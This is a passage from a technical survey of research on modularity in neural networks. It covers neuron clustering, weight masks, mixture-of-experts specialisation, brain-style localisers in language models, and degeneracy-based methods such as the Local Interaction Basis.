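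They built one graph from the network's weights, as in Filan and colleagues' earlier work, and another from the squared rank correlations between neurons' activations. For each graph, they clustered both the whole network at once and each layer together with its neighbours, which gives four clusterings per network. They then split every cluster at the layer boundaries and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from its layer.

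Hod and colleagues measured a group's importance by setting all weights into and out of it to zero and recording the drop in accuracy. They measured its coherence in three ways. The first, the class range, is the difference between the largest and smallest per-class drops in accuracy, so it is high if a group matters much more to some classes than to others. The second, the visualisation score, is how strongly the group responds to an image optimised to excite all of it. The third is whether the network confidently assigns that image to a class.

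Each group then gets a rank among 20, itself and its 19 random counterparts. The top rank corresponds to a percentile p of 0.025 and the bottom rank to 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of all n groups in a network:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i.

If the clusters were no different from random groups, F would be about 0.98. A higher value means unusually many clusters rank near the top. The effect measure compares scores instead of ranks, by averaging 2x/(x + μ) over the clusters, where x is a cluster's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups. A cluster that scores μ contributes 1, and no cluster can contribute more than 2.

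The table gives F for clusters found from the weights of the whole network, with the effect measure in brackets. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Network and data | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 (1.12) | 0.91 (0.70) | 1.32 (1.00) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 (0.84) | 0.84 (0.53) | 1.10 (1.00) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.68) | 2.12 (0.41) | 1.46 (0.87) |
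| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.21) | 0.49 (0.79) | 1.72 (1.04) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 (1.06) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.93) | 1.13 (0.96) | – |

### Why the two measures of importance disagree

Across all four clusterings, F for the accuracy drop was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases. The effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five cases, four of them in VGG-16. The two measures disagree most clearly for the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where F was 1.50 but the effect measure was 0.68.

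The logarithm in F gives top ranks far more influence than bottom ranks. A cluster that does more damage than all its random groups adds 3.69 to the sum, while one that does less than all of them still adds 0.03. If 40% of clusters ranked first and the other 60% ranked last, F would be 1.49. The CIFAR-10 result therefore suggests that some clusters matter greatly while the typical one matters less than a random group. Hod and colleagues count this as a success because the clustering has still found some groups that stand out.

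The effect measure is itself biased. Suppose half the clusters do no damage and the other half do twice as much as random groups. The average damage is then the same as for random groups, but the effect measure is only 0.67, because each additional unit of damage raises it by less. So a value of 0.68 doesn't show that the clusters do less damage on average than random groups, since very uneven damage alone could produce it.

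### Coherent about visual features, rarely about classes

Visualisation scores were significantly above chance in 15 of 20 cases, and four of the five failures were in the small convolutional networks. The class range passed in only two cases, both in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, and even there the effect measures were 0.41 and 0.69. The test of the network's confidence passed in four cases, by small margins.

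In VGG-16, F for the class range was 0.49, so removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. Removing a cluster also reduced accuracy more than removing a random group did. The clusters seem to do work that many classes need, as one would expect of a group that detects a texture or a shape.

Hod and colleagues also looked at perceptrons trained to add two digits shown side by side. They drew a picture of each first-layer cluster from the correlations between its neurons and the input pixels. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of neurons did so less. The earlier n-cut results for this task did not show whether any cluster processed one half, but these pictures are good evidence that some do. Hod and colleagues did not ablate the clusters in this experiment, so it shows only that they are selective.

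Hod and colleagues acknowledge that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of a specialisation that people can understand. They also note that the tests don't identify the sub-task a group performs or how groups relate to each other. They therefore recommend the method for screening a network for groups worth studying, which seems right given how uneven the clusters are.

### Neurons with similar inputs can have different effects

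There may be a simple reason why clusters can be coherent about inputs but not about classes. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared different ways to cluster the same neurons in 249 small perceptrons trained on MNIST. It used eight measures of similarity between pairs of neurons in the same layer. Four are upstream measures, based on how the inputs drive the neurons, such as whether their activations vary together across images. The other four are downstream measures, based on how the neurons affect the network's outputs or its error.

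For each measure, Lange and colleagues searched for the division into clusters with the highest modularity score Q. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other on which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures. Upstream and downstream clusters had little in common, though, and training reduced the difference only slightly. The visualisation score depends on what excites a group, while the class range depends on what the group does to the output, so a cluster could easily pass one test and fail the other. However, Lange and colleagues used very small networks on an easy task, and they doubt whether MNIST has a meaningful modular solution.

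Dropout raised Q more than any other kind of regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, although they had also expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. Lange and colleagues say this duplication has little to do with what people normally mean by a module. It may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' perceptrons more clusterable.

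Copies of the same detector could also inflate a cluster's importance. Removing a cluster that contains every copy removes the detector completely, while removing a random group of the same size leaves some copies in place. Hod and colleagues replied that clustering by activations should pick up copies more readily than clustering by weights, yet it didn't reliably give more important or coherent groups. But in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, clustering by activations gave visualisation scores of 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for clustering by weights. The two activation-based scores are weak evidence, because neurons with correlated activations are also likely to respond to the same image. The weight-based results for the ImageNet models are more convincing, although those clusters respond only about 10 to 20% more strongly than random groups.

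### Starting from the job

Another approach is to choose a job first and then search for the part of the network that does it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, search for individual weights instead of neurons. They argue that several computations can pass signals through the same neuron, even if each uses different weights.

Their method learns a mask, a list of which weights to keep, while the weights stay fixed. Each weight gets a number l, and the probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), which starts at 0.9. Training repeatedly samples masks and adjusts these numbers so that the masked network does the chosen job. A penalty pushes the probabilities down, so weights that the job doesn't need tend to be removed. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The mask can't rescale weights, because rescaling might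 create a new function instead of finding an existing one.

Applying the mask keeps only the selected weights. Inverting it removes them and keeps the rest, which also shows whether the network can still do other jobs. Csordás and colleagues did this for two pairs of tasks, all modulo 100, so chance accuracy is about 1%. In the first, the network adds two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. In the second, it adds or multiplies the same two numbers, depending on an extra input. The researchers used feedforward networks (perceptrons) and LSTMs, recurrent networks that process their input over several steps. The table shows accuracy on the two tasks after removing the weights selected for one of them.

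| Network and tasks (A, B) | Weights for A removed: A / B | Weights for B removed: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, two additions | 20% / 94% | 92% / 21% |
| LSTM, two additions | 2% / 100% | 99% / 2% |
| Feedforward, addition and multiplication | 13% / 69% | 20% / 17% |
| LSTM, addition and multiplication | 2% / 6% | 1% / 2% |

The two additions show a clear double dissociation, though Csordás and colleagues don't use the term, but addition and multiplication don't show one. Removing the multiplication weights ruined both operations, and in the LSTM, removing the addition weights did too. This may be partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Yet when only the weights in one operation's mask were kept, the network performed that operation with 100% accuracy and the other with 3% or less. That test alone would have suggested two separate modules.

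The modularity in the successful case is also strange, because both groups do the same job and an efficient network would have one adder and use it twice. To check that their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that both pairs of numbers reached its hidden layers in the same form, and the masks then overlapped almost completely. They conclude that networks share weights mainly where tasks share inputs and outputs, not where tasks are similar. A description of a network's modules could therefore include several copies of one function.

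When Csordás and colleagues removed one addition's weights from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers intact, the network still got around 90% on both additions. The hidden layers apparently contain other subnetworks that can perform that addition. A mask may therefore find one set of weights that performs a function but miss others.

On CIFAR-10, they compared a mask trained on all ten classes with masks trained on nine. Leaving out a class removed the weights that only this class needed. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the others fell little. When aeroplanes were left out, they were often misclassified as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. This looks very different from Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters are rarely specific to a class, but the masks select single weights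 rather than clusters of neurons, so they can separate classes that share every channel. The masks may also exaggerate the effect, because predicting the tenth class is always wrong on nine-class data, so training encourages the removal of weights that favour it.

### Parts of a single task

Adding and multiplying are separate tasks, but researchers looking for modules hope that a network also divides a single task into steps. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested this with puzzles in which the network must find the odd one out among four images. In three, one shape is inside another and touches it. The fourth breaks one or both conditions. The network could learn to check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn the combination as a single pattern.

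Lepori and colleagues trained networks on the combined rule and then learned a mask for one condition at a time. If the network checks the conditions separately, the masked network should do better on puzzles that depend on its own condition than on puzzles that depend on the other. Removing the same weights from the full network should make it do worse on the first kind of puzzle than on the second. They tested two image models, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, with rules that combined two of three conditions: inside, touching and the number of shapes. They also tested BERT-Small, a language model with four layers, on whether a verb agrees with its subject and whether a pronoun such as "himself" agrees with the noun it refers to.

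The masked networks did significantly better on their own condition in all 16 combinations of model, rule and condition. After removal, the difference was significant in only eight. Both conditions of a rule passed the removal test in two of the eight pairings of model and rule (ResNet50 on the rule combining inside and number, and BERT-Small on the pronoun rule). Each test used at most three trained networks for the image models and six for BERT-Small, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

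Finding a working subnetwork is weak evidence that a trained network divides separate jobs among its parts. Lepori and colleagues trained masks on randomly initialised networks and still found subnetworks that handled one condition and not the other. Removing those subnetworks, however, did not produce the expected pattern. In three of the six ResNet50 results, the trained networks did not differ significantly from the random ones.

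The positive results also need some caution, because the comparison with random networks may favour the trained ones. For each trained network and condition, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings of the mask search and chose the one that gave the largest separation on validation data after removal. They reused these settings for the random networks without a separate search.

ResNet50 seemed to handle touching, but not number, in a separate subnetwork. According to the counts Lepori and colleagues published, the subnetwork for touching included 31 to 42% of the weights in the masked layers in two of the three networks, compared with at most 2.5% for number. They describe the touching subnetwork as small, but a group that large is hardly a compact module, even if removing it harms mainly one condition.

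The method also requires researchers to specify the conditions in advance, so it can't discover a division of labour that nobody has thought of. For BERT-Small, the removal results were more consistent when training started from pretrained weights instead of random ones, but the image models showed no such benefit.

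## Are there modules inside language models?

The subnetworks in the last section came from small networks that did one or two tasks. A language model does thousands, so a division of labour might be more useful to it, but the weights show little sign of one. When Golechha and colleagues divided Pythia-70m into more than two clusters, the share of weight inside the clusters was close to chance. Most neurons in a language model are inactive on any given input, so researchers have also looked for groups in the model's activity.

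### Running only the neurons an input needs

A feed-forward (MLP) layer in a transformer takes a token's vector x and computes ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. A neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to this output, so the model could skip it without loss. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that in a fine-tuned T5-Large, a model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. In a randomly initialised model, about half of the neurons are active.

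The name comes from mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the kind whose routers pick a few experts for each token. MoEfication turns an ordinary trained model into one of these without changing its weights:

1. Run the model on training examples. For each pair of neurons in a layer, multiply their activations whenever both are active, and add up the products.
2. Treat these sums as edge weights in a graph, and split the graph into groups of 32 neurons with strong links inside. In T5-Large, each layer's 4,096 neurons form 128 groups.
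3. Train a small router to predict each group's total activation from the layer's input x.
4. For each new input, run only the groups with the highest predictions.

The models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10 to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share. The 3-billion-parameter T5 kept nearly 98% of its performance on two tasks with 10% of its neurons, while the 60-million-parameter version needed 30 to 40%.

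Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers are naturally mixtures of experts. Their baseline, which divides the neurons at random, makes this less convincing. The table gives T5-Large's accuracy on sentiment (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and reading comprehension (RACE), with 20% of its neurons running.

| Groups | What the router uses | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
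|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | trained predictions | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-active neurons | trained predictions | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | weights of one random member | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Co-active neurons | weights of one random member | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

With a trained router, random groups of neurons keep 92 to 98% of the full model's accuracy, and groups of neurons that tend to activate together keep 97 to 99%. So most of this accuracy comes from sparsity. Few neurons matter for any one input, and a good router can find groups that contain them, however the neurons are grouped.

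The last two rows are better evidence of real groups. In these rows, the router judges each group by the input weights of a single neuron in it. This fails almost completely for random groups but works moderately well for co-active ones, so one neuron in a co-active group indicates what the others will do.

That still isn't enough to call the groups modules, since co-active neurons may simply be near copies of each other. The method also groups each layer's neurons separately, so it can't show how groups in different layers interact. In T5-Small, some groups ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. Inputs that used the same rare group resembled each other, which suggests some specialisation, but inputs that shared one of the most frequently used groups did not.

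### Testing the groups for particular jobs

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked directly for groups of neurons with specific functions. They studied MoEfied groups in T5 and the built-in experts of Switch Transformer, with 16 per layer in both. They tested these with 576 yes-or-no problems: 529 on which of two senses a word has, 39 on whether a fact is correct, and 8 from standard classification tasks.

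For each problem, the researchers ranked sentences by a neuron's highest activation and measured how well this ranking separated sentences with one answer from those with the other. The 1% of neurons in a layer that did this best counted as specialised in that problem. A group of neurons counted as a "functional expert" if it contained more specialised neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001). The table shows the share of groups that met this threshold.

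| Groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, MoEfied groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, built-in experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

Random groups often pass the word-sense test because the test assumes that neurons are selected independently for each problem. In a trained model, the same neurons are among the best for many problems, so any group that happens to contain a few of them passes. Random groups are therefore the right baseline. Compared with them, the built-in experts are only somewhat more specialised in word senses but far more specialised in tasks. The T5 figures are a little circular, because MoEfication groups neurons that tend to be active together, and such neurons will tend to predict the same labels. Switch Transformer doesn't have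 this problem, because its experts exist before training starts.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained the base versions of both models from scratch to see when specialisation appears. They ranked the groups by how well they predicted each problem and compared the rankings at successive checkpoints. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while for single neurons this took about 75%. Rankings of random groups also settled more slowly than those of the real groups, so averaging over many neurons can't fully explain why the real groups' rankings settled sooner than those of single neurons.

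They conclude that training builds a coarse modular structure first and then refines the neurons. For T5, this conclusion is slightly too strong because the groups came from the final checkpoint. The result shows when those groups' roles stabilized, but not when training formed the groups.

The ablation results are less encouraging. In T5, the researchers added random noise to the groups that best predicted four tasks. Disturbing 10% of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level. Once the share exceeded 6%, disturbing groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually predictive neurons, which suggests that neurons in a group work together. But accuracy also fell on five tasks that were not used to choose the groups, and the researchers did not test random whole groups for comparison,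 so the chosen groups may just be important for all tasks.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues restricted the last four layers of Switch Transformer to a task's functional experts, or to an equal number of other experts, and then fine-tuned the model. The average score was 74.5 with the functional experts and 72.8 with the others, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model. A task hardly seems to need its own experts, at least after fine-tuning, which can shift the work to other experts.

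### Borrowing a test from brain research

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas with a "localiser", which compares a person's brain activity when reading sentences with their activity when reading strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same test, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They treated each coordinate of each transformer block's output vector as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then selected the units that most consistently responded more strongly to sentences than to made-up words.

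They then ablated these units in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, and compared the effect with ablating three random sets of the same size in each model. Models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish when the top 1% of units were removed, but still mostly produced the rest of the sentence when random units were removed. Removing as little as 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, whereas random removal had a minimal effect.

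So the units matter, but the damage is not selective. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input and therefore fails at every task posed in words. A part can be necessary for a task without being a module for that task, just as a computer needs its power cord to do arithmetic.

Localisers for other abilities gave mixed results. The localiser for reasoning compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and only three of ten models showed specialised units. The localiser for social inference compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and only four of the ten models showed them.

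*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports much cleaner results in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The study used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions, with a small difference that changed the answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is".

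Each neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two versions, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer with respect to that activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and the answer depends on its activation. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task, replacing those neurons' activations with their activations on the other version of the problem being tested. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

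| Domain | Its neurons changed, its other tasks | Its neurons changed, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons changed, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is close to a textbook double dissociation between language and formal reasoning, which is much stronger evidence of modules than general damage would be. The evidence for the social neurons is weaker because their ablation results were not statistically significant.

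The disagreement with AlKhamissi and colleagues about language probably comes from how each team chose and changed its units. Comparing sentences with non-words identifies the units the model needs to process sentences at all, while changing one grammatical cue identifies the neurons that carry that cue. Swapping those neurons' activations still lets the model process the rest of the sentence.

However, such a swap could miss some dependence between domains. Suppose a language neuron helps the model recognise that both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" are questions. Replacing the neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other would change nothing, even if arithmetic depends on the neuron. Setting neurons to zero avoids this problem, and Han and colleagues tried it in one 32-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 8.5 points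 and on other domains by 0.7, so the damage was still selective. But zeroing the neurons for physical and social reasoning lowered scores within those domains by only 3.7 and 1.5 points.

The separation also depends on looking only at the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues replaced the activations of 5% of the neurons instead of 0.1% in the same model, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. They also measured how many neurons two tasks share, as a percentage of all the neurons selected for either task:

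| Neurons selected per task | Shared, same domain | Shared, different domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.05%. Tasks in different domains therefore have far more neurons in common than chance predicts, though this may be partly because important neurons are concentrated in the same layers. Even within a domain, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share only about 23% of their selected neurons. A "formal reasoning module" would then be a family of partly overlapping sets of neurons rather than one fixed set.

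Tasks within a domain may also share neurons because they use similar words and templates. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by shared neurons, the four clusters matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering the tasks by prompt meaning, using a separate sentence-embedding model, scored 0.39. Similar wording may explain part of the structure but probably not all of it.

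They also ran the method on GPT-2, which could do only the language tasks, and found a clear grouping only for language. This control provides limited evidence because GPT-2 mostly ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem, so the method had little to detect.

Narrower language tasks can also share units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a localiser to find the units involved in 67 grammatical phenomena in seven open models. They found that the models use the same units for different types of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement. It may therefore be more natural to describe a group of units as handling agreement in general than subject-verb agreement alone.

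### Grouping attention heads by their response to data

Attention heads need a different approach, because they move information between tokens. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare heads by how each would respond to a slight change in the training data, such as a little more computer code. They call this response a susceptibility.

Retraining the model for every change would be expensive, so they estimate the response from random variations around the trained weights, favouring variations that keep the model's predictions good. For a head C and a token y in context x, the susceptibility is

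χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

Here L is the model's average loss (its prediction error), ℓ_xy is its loss on that token, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only the head's weights vary. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The researchers then standardise the values for each head. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the average loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the head seems to help predict it. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

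Baker and colleagues applied this to a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. They calculated susceptibilities for thousands of tokens from different kinds of text and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns across heads. They report that these patterns separate known groups of heads, including the induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared once, these heads help predict "Art" after the next "Prior".

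Agreement with groups already found by other methods is a useful check. But a single pattern explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads mostly respond alike and differ only in the small remainder. The susceptibilities also barely correlated with the change in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that susceptibilities measure something new, but it also means that ablation doesn't directly confirm the groups. The model also has only 16 heads, few enough to study one at a time.

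*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) studies Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna by connecting cognitive skills, datasets and model parts in one network. From this network it derives one graph of skills and another of model parts, and finds communities in both with the Louvain algorithm. It compares the skill communities with labels for cognitive functions. Agreement would show that the skills group sensibly, but not that any community of model parts has a distinct function. Showing that would still require a chance baseline and an ablation test for the model parts.

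### What built-in experts specialise in

The experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model already form a partition. The router might choose experts by topic, by token or in a way that has no simple description. Raw counts of the tokens each expert receives can't show which, because common words such as "the" make up so much of any text that every expert may appear to specialise in them.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore compares each expert's tokens with the average for its layer, and a score of zero means the proportions are identical. It scores the tokens an expert receives separately from the tokens its output makes more likely. This separation is sensible because an expert could receive mostly legal text but make only punctuation more likely.

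Topic and token are hard to separate because different topics use different words. An expert that handles the word "plaintiff" will look like an expert on law. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) controls for this by keeping only the token types that occur in all 18 of its text groups. The model still selected different neurons for the same tokens in different domains, so the context matters as well as the token. But only 6 to 11 token types remained, covering 9 to 16% of positions. These are presumably very common words and punctuation, and content words may behave differently.

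The same analysis found domain-specific neurons inside experts that serve several domains. If this holds widely, experts are the wrong units for finding topic modules, even though they are the units engineers built.

*What Gets Activated* (2026) tests experts in versions of Mixtral, DeepSeek and Qwen by raising or lowering the weight the router gives to experts associated with a domain. Accuracy on mathematics was 1 to 5 points higher with the weights raised than with them lowered, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was 1 to 3 points higher. These small differences would be evidence of specialisation only if they exceeded the effect of changing random experts and other subjects were largely unaffected.

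Training can encourage a clearer division by topic. *EMO* (2026) describes an MoE model trained so that all tokens in a document use a shared pool of experts. Its groups of experts follow topics more than surface patterns in the tokens, and a small fraction of the experts can still work well without the rest. The paper contrasts this with the specialisation in standard MoE models, which suggests that having separate experts is not enough to produce modules for topics.

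## Can a new basis for the activations reveal hidden modules?

The groups in the last two sections consisted of neurons, attention heads or built-in experts, which are all parts that the architecture provides. A network may also contain separate computations that run along other directions in its activations. A graph of its neurons would then look densely connected even if the computations were cleanly separated.

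For example, suppose one computation triples a number a and another passes on a number b unchanged. If one neuron in each layer carries a and another carries b, the weight matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the graph has two disconnected pieces. If we rotate both layers by 45 degrees, so that one neuron carries (a − b)/√2 and the other carries (a + b)/√2, the computation stays the same but the weight matrix now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Every neuron then has an edge to every neuron in the next layer, and even the best split into two pairs leaves a third of each cluster's weight on edges between the clusters.

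A ReLU limits this freedom, because rotating its inputs changes which values it sets to zero. But no such function acts on the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, so training puts little pressure on computations to line up with them. Changing to the right basis would separate the two computations again, but a layer has infinitely many bases, and nobody knows the right one in advance.

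### Freedom in the weights

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose choosing the basis by finding which parts of the network don't affect its outputs. They start from degeneracy, the fact that many parameter settings implement the same function. In an attention head, the matrices W_O and W_V affect the output only through their product, W_O·W_V, so multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives the even simpler example of swapping two hidden units along with their weights.

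These freedoms exist in every network with the same architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues identify others that depend on what the network has learned and on its data. One arises when activations in a layer are linearly dependent. Suppose a neuron's activation always equals the sum of two others. We can then add any amount to the weights leaving those two neurons and subtract the same amount from the weight leaving the first, and the next layer receives the same input. We can do this separately for each neuron in the next layer, so a single dependence gives one freedom per neuron in that layer. The black border pixels of MNIST are the simplest example of such a dependence.

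Gradients measure how small changes inside the network affect its outputs. If the gradient along some direction in a layer is always zero, the weights that feed this direction can also vary without changing the outputs. This may hold only for small changes to the weights, since larger ones can have effects that the gradient doesn't capture.

ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised, are another source of degeneracy. When these neurons are on, they pass their inputs along unchanged, and when they are off, they all output zero. One can therefore mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, as long as the mixing doesn't alter when the neurons switch on. A block of k synchronised neurons with independent inputs gives k² free directions, compared with k from rescaling each neuron separately.

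These free weights can appear as edges in a connection graph even though they have no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect a description that ignores them to have fewer interactions. They offer a proof for fully connected ReLU networks with exact degeneracies. For every parameter freed by dependent activations or synchronised neurons, they construct a description in which at least one more pair of directions in adjacent layers doesn't interact.

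The half of the proof about dependent activations is straightforward, since it sets the redundant weights to zero. The half about synchronised neurons seems to need an extra condition. It mixes the neurons using the inverse of a block of weights. This inverse can have negative entries, so the mixing can turn a positive input negative, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the construction too cumbersome for real networks, where dependence is only approximate.

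### Counting the parameters that matter

To compare networks, one needs a way to measure degeneracy. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, does so with the learning coefficient λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings with a loss less than ε above the minimum. Then

λ = lim d(log V)/d(log ε) as ε → 0.

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc with area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ doesn't matter, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. In these simple cases, 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss. A lower λ means more degeneracy.

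Bushnaq and colleagues make two changes so that λ describes the function a particular network computes. They replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. Under the training loss, two networks that make different mistakes but score equally well would count as the same. They also keep ε at a fixed tolerance instead of shrinking it to zero, so that tiny differences count as noise. They define the effective parameter count as 2λ at this tolerance.

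The count depends on the tolerance. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, the count is ½ at coarse tolerances, where the fourth-power term dominates, and 1 at very fine tolerances, where the squared term dominates. Bushnaq and colleagues say that choosing the tolerance is still an open problem.

### Why modules might be more degenerate

The argument for modules depends on how separate free directions combine. Suppose the loss is w₁²w₂². Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 0, we can change either parameter alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The settings with zero loss form a cross instead of a plane, so there is only one degree of freedom even though there are two free directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives λ = ½ for this loss, which also corresponds to one effective parameter.

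If two modules share no variables and don't interact, changing one can't remove a degree of freedom from the other, so their degrees of freedom add up. But if module A passes a variable to module B, only changes in A that keep this variable the same are sure to leave B's degrees of freedom intact. Each additional variable A passes adds another constraint. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, all else equal, networks with weakly interacting modules have more degeneracy, and that training should therefore favour them.

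Bushnaq and colleagues also estimate how a connection's strength affects the number of degrees of freedom it removes. For a connection of weight w, that number is proportional to log(w/√ε), and it counts as zero when w is below √ε. If √ε is 0.01, two connections of weight 0.1 remove as many degrees of freedom as one connection of weight 1, although an n-cut would count the single connection five times as heavily as the pair. The formula therefore favours modules that communicate through one strong channel over modules with many moderate links, which fits the hope that a digit-reading module passes on only a digit. The formula assumes that the constraints are independent and would have equal effects at equal weight, and Bushnaq and colleagues offer it only as a rough starting guess.

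This argument has much stronger support for Bayesian learners than for gradient descent. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, the learning coefficient determines which of several solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner favours. Such a learner weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, and Watanabe proved how it behaves as the data grow without limit. Gradient descent instead follows one path from one starting point. Whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety*. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves note that the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only to the global minimum of the loss.

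A direct calculation shows that freedoms add up for two modules with separate inputs and outputs. The calculation holds the weights between the modules at zero, so it doesn't cover any further free directions that varying those weights might provide. For modules that interact, the argument is heuristic.

Even if modularity increases degeneracy when all else is equal, the most degenerate solution to a real task may not be modular. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that non-modular solutions may be far more numerous, or that a network may have no modular solution with a low loss. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an advantage, but reuse might be one. Sharing one adder between two tasks makes a network less modular, but it takes fewer effective parameters than two separate adders. The degeneracy argument is therefore a reason to look for modules in a better basis,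 but only weak evidence that they exist.

### Building the Local Interaction Basis

The same team turned the theory into a method and tested it in *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024). The method describes each layer's activations using directions that affect the next layer and, the team hopes, interact with only a few directions there.

The method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It also uses the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each quantity in the next layer changes when each quantity in this layer changes slightly. For every layer except the last, the steps are:

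1. Subtract the average activations and rotate the layer to its principal components.
2. Drop the directions that are almost constant over the data. By default, the cutoff is an eigenvalue below 10⁻¹⁵.
3. Rescale each remaining direction so that it has a variance of 1, which is called whitening.
4. For every input, compute the Jacobian from these directions to the next layer's finished basis. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix.
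5. Find this matrix's right singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions in the current layer, ordered by how strongly the next layer responds to them. Rotate the activations to these directions.
6. Drop the directions to which the next layer doesn't respond, and multiply each of the others by its singular value, which measures the strength of the response.

In one formula, the new activations are

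f̂ = Λ^½ V (D^½)⁺ U H f.

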